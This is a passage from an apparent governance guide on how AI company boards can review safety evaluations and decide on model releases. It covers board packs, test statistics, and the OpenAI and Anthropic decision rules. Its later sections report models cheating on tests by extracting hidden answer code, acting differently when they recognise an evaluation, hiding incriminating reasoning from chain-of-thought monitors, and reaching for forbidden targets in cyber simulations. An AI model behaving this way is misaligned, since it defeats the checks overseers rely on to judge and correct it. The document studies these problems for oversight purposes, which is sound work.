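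In Musk v. Altman, the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyers put forward a version involving a different model. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others it did not need one. When Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion on facts Molo still had to prove, so his answer is not evidence that the events happened. GPT-4 Turbo came out about a year after the reported test in India, so the two accounts probably concern separate events.

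The jury also watched recorded testimony from Natasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018 and voted to dismiss Altman. She said the nonprofit's structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed. Her complaints about Altman included lies and resistance to oversight, and she testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She has an interest in defending the dismissal, and the quoted parts of her testimony do not identify a test result that management withheld.

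OpenAI's general response to its former directors is to cite the independent review that attributed Sam Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust. That finding doesn't show that the directors had reliable information, and a board that no longer trusts its chief executive's reports has trouble getting information it can rely on, whatever the subject.

If Hagey's account is right, the hallway conversation was a second channel of the kind in the calculation, and it worked only because the director happened to meet an employee who knew about the test and was willing to mention it. OpenAI's newer rules would help with part of this, since Kolter now receives the safety information that the commercial board receives. But at that six-hour meeting, he would have learned as little as everyone else in the room.

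### A minimum board pack

A committee could prevent many of these losses by specifying the papers it must receive before it considers a model. Much of the material in the pack proposed below should already exist, because both companies' policies require staff to document most of it.

1. A two-page summary by the lead tester. It states what management wants to do, the main evidence for it and the strongest evidence against it. The tester writes it because the team launching the model has more reason to be optimistic.

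2. A register of tests. It lists every test that the safety framework or the test plan called for, with the version of the model, the date and the outcome. It also shows which tests staff repeated, changed or dropped. A crashed run or a missing test then takes up a line that a director can ask about.

3. The testers' reservations in their own words, with management's reply beside each one. A team without reservations signs a statement to that effect, so directors can tell a clean result from a lost page.

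4. The internal recommendation and any dissents. At OpenAI this would be the SAG's advice, including minority views, and at Anthropic the internal feedback on the Risk Report. If the chief executive departs from the advice, he gives his reasons here.

5. Outside evaluators' complete reports. The evaluators send them to the committee and to management at the same time. This closes the gap in Anthropic's list of papers and preserves the independence that gives a second channel its value.

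6. A page of changes since the last pack. It covers changes to the tests, the scoring, the thresholds and the safeguards. At Clovis, such a page would have stated in a full sentence that the company was counting unconfirmed responses.

7. The conditions that would reopen the decision. OpenAI already undertakes to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk "may no longer hold". Directors need that list so that they can recognise such a change after the launch.

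8. The full underlying reports, exactly as the executives received them. These are the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports at OpenAI and the Risk Report at Anthropic, with the names of staff who can answer questions about them.

The pack should arrive at least five working days before the committee meets, and a late pack should automatically postpone the decision. Without that rule, management could comply by sending 300 pages the night before. An urgent fix to a model that is already causing harm would need an exception, with the rest of the papers following within days.

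The pack has limits. A tester who fears for her job may sign the statement that she has no reservations, and nobody can list a danger that no test looked for. Executives could also treat the pack as all the committee is entitled to see. The committee's written terms should therefore say that the pack is a minimum and that the committee can demand more.

### Would raw results swamp directors?

Executives can fairly object that giving directors more documents may leave them less informed. One automated test can produce thousands of transcripts, and a director with no training in the subject could focus on an odd but harmless answer and miss a serious weakness in the test. A huge pack can also protect management, which can say after an accident that the pack included the warning. At Clovis, the crucial word was easy to overlook among so much trial data.

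The objection is a strong reason not to send directors everything, but the proposed pack is short. Suppose the summary takes two pages, the register three, the reservations three, the recommendation and dissents together two, and the remaining two lists one page each. At three minutes a page, a member would read these 12 pages in 36 minutes. If members have 5.5 hours of reading time per release, as assumed earlier, that leaves almost five hours for the outside evaluators' reports and any parts of the full reports that look doubtful.

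Access to raw results is useful even if directors rarely open them. A committee member with technical training, or an analyst who works for the committee, could choose 30 transcripts at random and check whether the scores match what the model wrote. If one transcript in ten were scored wrongly, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mistake. Testers who know that someone may check also have a reason to make their written reports match the data.

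The need for secrecy is a better reason than volume to restrict directors' access to raw results. Transcripts from a biological weapons evaluation of a model may contain dangerous instructions, and each extra copy could leak. Directors could read them on a secure computer at the company's offices, which is inconvenient but workable for a handful of people.

Engineers may be less candid if they expect directors, and perhaps later a court, to read their working notes. They may write fewer notes or raise their doubts only in conversation. Those doubts would then be missing from the written record before the first handover, and no board pack could include them. A committee can reduce this risk by routinely asking for finished reports and signed statements of reservations, and requesting working notes only when those papers conflict.

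## Reading a safety evaluation report

A director without technical training can question a safety evaluation report by asking what the evaluators tested, which version of the model they used, how hard they tried, how certain the result is, and what would have changed their conclusion. Staff who know the work can usually answer each question in a few sentences. "We don't know" is also a useful answer, because directors can then decide whether to wait for a better one.

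Reports published in 2026 are good to practice on. Some of the most useful come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models and is open about the weaknesses of its tests.

### What did the testers test?

A test often covers less than its name suggests. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32.

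AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access. In the test, the model started with that access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, so a board slide would be just as wrong to rule that out as to say "the model can take over company networks".

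The choice of test also changes the headline number. Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, but succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that each test a single hacking skill. A summary could truthfully give either 30% or 73% as the model's score in cyber tests.

A failed test needs the same care. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the model can attack industrial equipment, even though it would be accurate to say that the model "failed the industrial systems test."

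By December 2026, AISI had tested models on a cyber range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main caveats. The range had automatic protection software but no security team, the goal was narrow, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

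Directors should ask whether each caveat makes the model look more or less dangerous than it is. The configuration error and the missing security team both made the attack easier, so they make the model look more dangerous. A limit on the model's time or budget makes an attack harder, so it has the opposite effect. A list of caveats that omits this information creates general doubt, which readers can use to dismiss any result they dislike.

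AISI also ran the December tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, which is a sensible way to find out what a model can do if someone steals it or gets around its protections. Directors deciding on a release usually also need results from a separate test with the safeguards on, because tests without them don't measure what an ordinary customer could get the model to do.

### Which version did they test?

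Developers often keep training a model while others are testing it. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, and two checkpoints with the same product name can differ in ability. AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview after its first report on the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. It also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

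A board that read only the first report before approving the newer checkpoint for release would have seen correct figures, but for an earlier checkpoint that could not finish Cooling Tower. The directors would not have learned from that report that the newer one could. AISI warns that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of its capabilities, even without a new release.

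The same confusion affected public debate. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that some of the test results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing participants was much stronger. Two directors could have the same argument in a committee meeting, each quoting an accurate score for a different version.

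The tested version can also be stronger than the released one. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the evaluator METR received an early version of an Anthropic model that was better at AI research than the released version. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, after the December cyber tests, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the model had gone on sale with stricter safeguards. That reply matters for the risk from customers, but much less for the risk from internal deployment if staff use the model without those safeguards.

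The simplest thing directors can ask for is the date of the checkpoint that staff tested, next to the date of the one they want to release. If the dates differ, directors need to know what changed and which tests staff have repeated. Changes to safeguards and tools count too. If, after testing, a model gains the ability to run programs, it may be more dangerous even without further training.

### How hard did they try?

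A model can score badly because it lacks an ability or because the testers gave it too little chance to show it. Testers limit how many tokens, or small pieces of text, a model can use, and a higher limit lets it reason for longer and try more approaches. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

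For a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens to compare results over time. It acknowledged that this limit understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. A director who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model could not reliably solve the sixth task, when it only needed more tokens.

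Most directors will find money easier to judge than tokens. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A criminal gang could afford to spend far more, and a government could spend thousands of times as much. Directors can ask what a determined attacker with a large budget would do that the testers did not. AISI said that better software around the model, more money or a person guiding it could all improve the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI stressed that its figures show the models' minimum capabilities.

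Operational problems can also lower a score. Anthropic ran a biology exercise in which teams of specialists worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the company's account, quoted by thezvi, the teams reported significant operational problems that were not necessarily the model's fault. If the model would have helped them more with better software, the exercise underestimated its ability to help.

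Low effort also makes a model look safer in tests of its safeguards, because a tester who gives up quickly will break through them less often. A team with a launch date has little reason to spend another week on testing that could make the model look less safe.

### How certain is the result?

Suppose staff send a model 20 dangerous requests, the safeguards block every one, and the summary reads "no failures in 20 runs". The safeguards could still have a serious weakness, because safeguards that fail occasionally will often block 20 requests in a row.

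If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of one clean run is 1 − *p*, and the chance of 20 in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The usual 95% standard rules out a failure rate only if it would make 20 clean runs less than 5% likely. (1 − *p*)²⁰ equals 5% when *p* is about 14%, so the test can't rule out that the safeguards fail about one time in seven.

A reader can also assume a failure rate and calculate how likely the test is to detect it. If the safeguards fail 1% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 20 runs is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so the test would miss the problem more than four times out of five.

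| Runs without a failure | Highest true failure rate still plausible (95% one-sided bound) | Chance that a 1% failure rate would have shown up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 18% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | More than 99.9% |

When every test run is clean, dividing three by the number of runs gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. For 300 runs, the limit is 1%. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm a failure can do and how often someone can try. A customer who sends 300 different requests for help with a biological weapon has about a 95% chance of getting at least one past safeguards that fail 1% of the time, and one answer may be all the help they need.

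Success rates are also uncertain when there are few runs. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. If the true rate were 7%, the checkpoint would complete three or more of ten attempts only about one time in forty, and if it were 65%, it would complete three or fewer about as rarely. The newer checkpoint completed 6 of 10, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88%.

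The two intervals overlap a great deal. If the checkpoints were equally good and had nine completions between them in 20 attempts, luck alone would produce a gap of at least three completions about 37% of the time. So these counts don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better at this range, though its success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it was. A cautious director would use the newer result either way, because it comes from the more recent model and is consistent with a true success rate as high as 88%.

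Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about how reliably a model can do a task. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs. By the same method as before, its true success rate could be as low as 78%. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The missing run hardly matters here, but a director should always ask how many runs staff started as well as how many they counted.

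These calculations treat the runs as independent trials under the same conditions. If the runs are 20 slightly reworded versions of one request, they are closer to one test than to 20, so the real uncertainty would be larger than the table shows. Repeating a badly chosen test makes the result more precise, but the test still measures the wrong thing.

#### How a scoring rule changes the answer

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the suite as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

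GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer. The same runs gave three very different results depending on how METR counted such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
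| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

According to Transformer, the first figure put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The last equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Both alternative estimates lie outside the first estimate's interval of 5 to 40 hours, which accounts for uncertainty from the limited sample of tasks and runs but not for uncertainty about the scoring rule. A director who sees a narrow interval may therefore think a result is much more certain than it is.

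No rule for scoring cheating attempts is clearly correct. Counting them as failures makes sense because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task honestly. But the model may have been able to solve the task and taken a shortcut instead, and stealing the answer can require considerable skill. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

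METR, not OpenAI's management, chose the rule, and it published all three figures with a warning that none was a robust measure of the model's abilities. Inside a company, management would choose the rule and write the summary. A summary that gave only "time horizon: 11.3 hours" would be accurate, but it would hide that choice from directors, much as Clovis's single response rate hid its unconfirmed responses. Directors should ask which runs staff excluded or reclassified, and what the result would have been under other reasonable rules.

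#### Models that recognise a test

More runs also won't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model showed significant rates of awareness that it was being evaluated, which it did not always put into words. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more often than earlier models had.

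A model might behave well in tests and worse in real use, and there is some evidence for this concern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task telling the model that the task was part of a test of behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34% without it. The previous version's rate barely changed. The experiment used one artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

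Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the opposite pattern in a different test, which measured whether six models respected warnings while they worked. All six did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in similar real use. What a model believed the test was for seemed to matter more than whether it noticed the test. Models that correctly guessed the purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the genuine warnings for a trick. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match tests with real cases.

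Directors therefore can't discount every reassuring result by the same amount. They can ask how often the model seemed to recognise the test and how its behaviour differed when it did. Staff may be able to answer only the first question. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, test awareness changed the model's behaviour.

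Anthropic has sometimes tried to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. When it suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, with limited effects elsewhere, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Directors can ask for this kind of comparison without understanding how researchers carry it out.

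Developers also check models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This check has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The full system card calls the drop in how well people can monitor that reasoning "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

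OpenAI adds that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke fewer safety and security rules overall than its predecessor. Those findings are encouraging, but less so if they rely on the same reasoning text that has become harder to monitor. A director should ask which conclusions would still hold if nobody could trust the model's written reasoning.

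METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had caught it and told METR, so OpenAI would probably catch something worse too. If a later model showed far less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection, though it could also be better behaved. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test cannot settle which is true, and that testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell.

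### What would have changed the conclusion?

The recommendation in a report depends on only some of the report's figures. Directors can find out which by asking staff what they would have recommended if a particular result had been twice as bad. If the recommendation would have been the same, the committee should focus on the evidence it does depend on.

METR concluded in its report that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, even though it did not trust any of its three time horizons. It relied instead on the general trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This was reasonable and METR explained it openly, but the outside evaluator's conclusion still depended partly on the company's own numbers. A committee that wanted to check the conclusion would need to examine those scores and could spend less time on the 11.3-hour estimate.

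The deciding evidence is harder to find when a threshold is vague. In the biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biological threshold. thezvi agrees with the decision, but he asks what higher number would have changed it. If nobody can answer, each new model can be slightly more capable than the last without anyone ever having to decide that the threshold has been crossed.

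Before they run a test, staff should therefore write down the result that would lead them to recommend a delay. OpenAI already does something similar by setting scores for its automated tests in advance. A written prediction also makes it harder to describe a surprising result as one more step in a familiar trend. Engadget reports, for example, that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, and that its chief executive admitted he had expected the range to last much longer.

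A preset score can't cover every reason to change course. In a system card of September 2026, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models at "low rather than very low". It cited greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cyber evaluations, a reason it had already discussed in its August Risk Report. The card gives the old rating, the new one and the reason for the change. A summary for directors should do the same, because directors who see only "low" could mistake it for good news.

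### What directors must leave to experts

Even with the five questions, a director needs specialists to judge whether a simulated network resembles a real one, whether a laboratory task captures the hardest part of making a weapon, and whether a transcript shows a model cheating, misunderstanding the task or finding a clever solution. Directors also need specialists to assess the choice of statistical method, how well the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and what signals inside the model mean.

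Experts disagree about many of these matters. A committee can't settle a technical dispute by vote, but it can ask each side what evidence would change its mind and whether anyone could collect it before the release. If no one can, directors may have to plan as if the more pessimistic side is right.

Experts shouldn't make every judgement, though. A specialist can estimate that safeguards fail no more than 1% of the time, but her training doesn't qualify her to decide whether the public should bear that risk for the sake of an earlier launch. Directors are responsible for deciding that, how much uncertainty is acceptable, and whether to delay the launch for two more weeks of testing.

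### A summary before and after the questions

The model and results in this example are invented, although some of the counts match the worked examples. A committee might first receive this summary:

> Model A completed the 32-step network attack test in only 3 of 10 runs. Its safeguards blocked all 20 harmful requests. Cyber risk remains low. Staff recommend release on Monday.

The committee asks its five questions, and the lead tester rewrites the page without running any new tests:

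> The testers checked whether Model A could take over a simulated office network, starting from inside it and with nobody defending it. They have not tried a defended network. They also sent the model 20 single-message requests in English for help with cyberattacks, with its safeguards on. Both tests used the checkpoint of 2 March. The company then trained the model for two more weeks, and nobody has run either test on the checkpoint it plans to release. Each attack run had a limit of 100 million tokens, which cost about $200, and the model worked without a human expert. It was still making progress when it reached the limit. The model completed 3 of 10 attack runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. In two other runs, it reached the goal through a flaw in the test software. The testers counted these as failures; counting them as successes would give 5 of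 10. The safeguards blocked all 20 requests, but their true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. The model mentioned a possible test in 9 of those 20 runs, and the testers do not know how this affected its answers. They would advise against release if the final checkpoint took over a defended network even once, or if any of 300 varied requests got past the safeguards. One tester considers the first condition too strict, because real companies also have security teams. Last quarter's model had a cyber risk rating of "very low". Staff now recommend a two-week delay to run both tests.

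## Deciding whether a model is released

After reviewing a board pack, a safety committee can approve the release, approve it with conditions, ask for more evidence, delay the release or halt it. How freely directors can choose depends on when they meet and what happens if they don't reach a decision.

### Five choices

| Choice | What the company does next | When it fits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
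| Approve | Releases the model as planned | The tests cover the version going on sale, and the safeguards hold | Directors approve a summary they have not checked |
| Approve with conditions | Releases it to fewer people, with fewer features or under closer monitoring | The danger comes from particular users or uses | The company relaxes the conditions one at a time |
| Ask for more evidence | Runs a named test and reports back | One missing result could change the decision | Staff send more pages but no answer |
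| Delay | Fixes a named problem before release | Staff understand the problem and can repair it | Nobody has defined what counts as repaired |
| Halt | Shelves the model | No available safeguard is good enough | Employees carry on using the model internally |

Conditions on a release are attractive because they let a company sell a model for most uses while restricting the dangerous ones. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lists several, including identity checks on customers, limits on how much they can use a model, and release to gradually wider groups. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) should try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours conditions over delay. Directors don't have to follow that instruction, but the advice they receive will already reflect it.

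Conditions are also harder to police than a delay. A company can open a model to a few hundred testers, then to business customers, then to everyone, and each step looks small compared with the last. OpenAI treats a significant change in how people can use a model as a new deployment if the earlier safety reports no longer apply, but someone in management has to notice that they don't. A committee can avoid the problem by approving only the first step and requiring the company to seek approval for the next.

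A delay needs a condition for ending it, such as rerunning a failed test. Without one, the delay can become a halt that nobody decided on, or end when executives lose patience.

### The default and the date

If directors do nothing, a release that needs their approval waits, while one they can only halt goes ahead. Suppose the two members of Anthropic's committee disagree about a model, or one of them can't be reached. The company can't release the model if it needs the committee's approval, but it can if the committee only has the power to halt releases. It is not established whether Anthropic's committee has either power.

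Even an approval right is much weaker if the committee meets only a few days before launch. Suppose directors want a test that takes ten working days. If they ask for it 20 working days before the launch, the company can keep its launch date. If they ask three working days before, the launch slips by seven, after the company has briefed customers and reserved computing capacity. Because that delay would be visible and expensive, directors who are only mildly worried may settle for a promise to run the test after release.

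A late review also limits what staff can fix. In a few days they can tighten a filter or restrict who gets access, but they can't retrain a model that tends to exceed its instructions.

A committee could instead approve the test plan and the conditions for release while the model is still in training, look at early results, and use the last meeting to review what has changed. OpenAI's current process has suitable points for this, because it requires a safety review before a model moves from research in sealed environments to use by employees, and another before release to the public. But it is unclear from the wording of the process whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) takes part in any of these reviews.

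### What Kolter said under oath

Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release. He gave a partial answer on 12 May 2026, when he testified in Musk v. Altman that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript as quoted by the Not For Private Gain coalition. He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, which "wound up actually causing a delay of the model". According to the coalition's summary, he also said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests.

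Kolter's quoted answers do not identify the models, the dates, the reasons or the length of the delays. Both requests could have concerned the same model. It is also unclear whether "requested" meant "ordered". The testimony came three months before OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra, so it does not cover that decision.

OpenAI's memorandum with California gives the SSC an approval right "consistent with current practice" but does not describe that practice. Kolter's account suggests that major releases did wait for the SSC, since a request for data can hold up a launch only if the company is waiting for the committee to finish. This supports a broad reading of the right, but only moderately, because executives might have waited out of courtesy and some of the delays may have come after the memorandum.

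In September 2024, OpenAI reported that the SSC had reviewed the test results for o1, a model trained to reason at length, and the criteria for launching it. Seeing both is useful because directors cannot tell from the results alone whether the criteria were sensible. But the review was probably advisory, because OpenAI had released a preview of o1 a few days before the board gave the committee authority to delay releases.

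Whether two formal delays is a lot depends partly on how many releases the SSC reviewed. It had held its authority for about 20 months when Kolter testified. If it reviewed eight major releases a year, the rate assumed earlier for illustration, it saw about 13 and formally delayed up to two, or roughly one in seven, which would make it an active committee. If it also reviewed smaller updates, for a total of 30 reviews a year, the figure would be one in 25. Even the true rate wouldn't show how vigilant the committee is, because a vigilant committee has little to delay when the company prepares its models well. It would be more useful to know how many releases went ahead that the committee should have stopped, but nobody outside OpenAI has the evidence to count them.

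Executives' lack of pushback is just as ambiguous. They may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked for delays only when they were already willing to wait. We could tell which if a delay had made the company miss an important launch, but it is unclear whether either request did.

Kolter had some reason to present the committee favourably. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's suit claimed OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission, and an effective SSC was evidence against that claim. Still, he was under oath, and Not For Private Gain, a persistent critic, accepts his account. It rates OpenAI "compliant" with the promise that the SSC may require safeguards or halt a release. That rating is slightly generous, because the testimony shows that the committee can obtain delays, but not that it could stop a model executives were determined to sell.

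### Who decides at OpenAI

Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG can recommend a release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend different conditions. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk. The SSC can review these decisions, but the framework gives the board the power to "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". Going by the framework alone, an approved release goes ahead unless the full board stops it.

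OpenAI wrote this in April 2025, six months before the restructuring created two boards and before OpenAI confirmed in the memorandum that the SSC itself can halt a release. The coalition complains that OpenAI has not updated the framework to reflect these changes. The memorandum and the contract behind it bind the company, so they would presumably override an internal policy. But employees use the framework to prepare launches, and one who followed it exactly would not learn that the release might need the SSC's approval.

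It is also unclear who may change the framework. In 2024 OpenAI announced that the SSC would approve the framework. Under the 2025 text, the SAG reviews proposed changes and leadership decides on them in the usual way. Perhaps the SSC approves them afterwards, but that step is not in the text. This uncertainty mattered in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI set out to revise its rules while a model was awaiting release under them.

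OpenAI's 2023 framework set a fixed ceiling for release, a score of "medium". The 2025 version has no "low" or "medium" levels, and OpenAI can release a model with "High" capability once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI had a technical reason for the change. It considered re-running capability tests on a model with safeguards a flawed way to measure risk, and preferred to assess each safeguard separately. But a fixed ceiling is easier for a director to enforce, because an executive can dispute whether safeguards are sufficient but not whether a score of "high" exceeds a limit of "medium".

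The 2025 revision also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions make the clause narrower than Fortune (2025) suggests in its report that OpenAI might now release even a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does not call for a vote by the board or the SSC.

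### Who decides at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust vote only when a comparison with other companies' systems plays a major role in the case for release. It is unclear whether the new safety and risk committee has a part in that vote. OpenAI's framework only lets directors reverse a decision after it is made.

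This arrangement dates from version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, which also removed the company's pledge to pause if the required safeguards were not ready. Even before that, under a footnote in version 2, which was in force during 2025, Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. The executives now have more discretion to weigh what a pause would achieve.

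The argument for the change is that a developer that stops alone may reduce the total risk very little and may leave the lead to less careful companies. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, so each can find a reason to continue when all of them ought to stop. The change also makes it harder for directors to object. Under the old pledge, a director could point to a missing safeguard and hold the company to its promise, unless the exception applied. Now she has to persuade her colleagues that the executives' overall judgement is wrong, usually with less technical knowledge than the executives have.

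### GPT-6 Astra: a release under unfinished rules

In August 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework, for cyberattack capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
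|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
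| 3 September | Began the release, according to AFP |

At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI had specified none, because it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

The coalition Not For Private Gain, writing just before the release, found that OpenAI had not made the update. It argued that OpenAI was improvising Astra's protections "at the moment of need" when it should have drawn them from standards set in advance, but credited the company with recognising the problem. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported on 18 August that the rewriting was under way and that most of the existing document dated from 2023. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since published a new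 version.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI answered the coalition directly, but its own announcements could support a reply. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists new controls, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and better protection against model theft. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds stricter rules for training. OpenAI could therefore claim that it specified safeguards before the release, since the rule does not require them to appear in the framework itself.

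The company also published evidence that the safeguards worked. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra never did. The release was conditional, because OpenAI at first restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

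The defence is reasonably good for the release but weaker for the weeks before it. Some Astra training and evaluation continued in August under the new controls, although the rule calls for development to halt until the standards exist. OpenAI could answer that Astra was only possibly Critical until 1 September. But a halt that begins only after a company has proved the danger gives no protection while the company is still proving it.

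The missing standards would also have made a committee's job harder. Astra still complied with 8.5% of the trick requests, though other filters and monitors might catch those, and the requests were probably harder than most real ones. OpenAI had published no limit for a Critical model, so directors reviewing the release would have had to judge the pass mark and the score together, and a company is unlikely to fail a test if it sets the pass mark after seeing the score.

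A state penalty for breaking the halt rule also looks unlikely. The coalition points out that the rule is missing from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with California's SB 53.

The SSC's part in this is unknown. OpenAI mentioned neither the committee nor the SAG in any of the three announcements. Since the framework requires the SAG to assess every such release, the omission is poor evidence that the SSC stayed out. The delays and restrictions do not show that the SSC insisted on them, since executives could have chosen them alone. Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September, so he had no vote on whether to begin the release.

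### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

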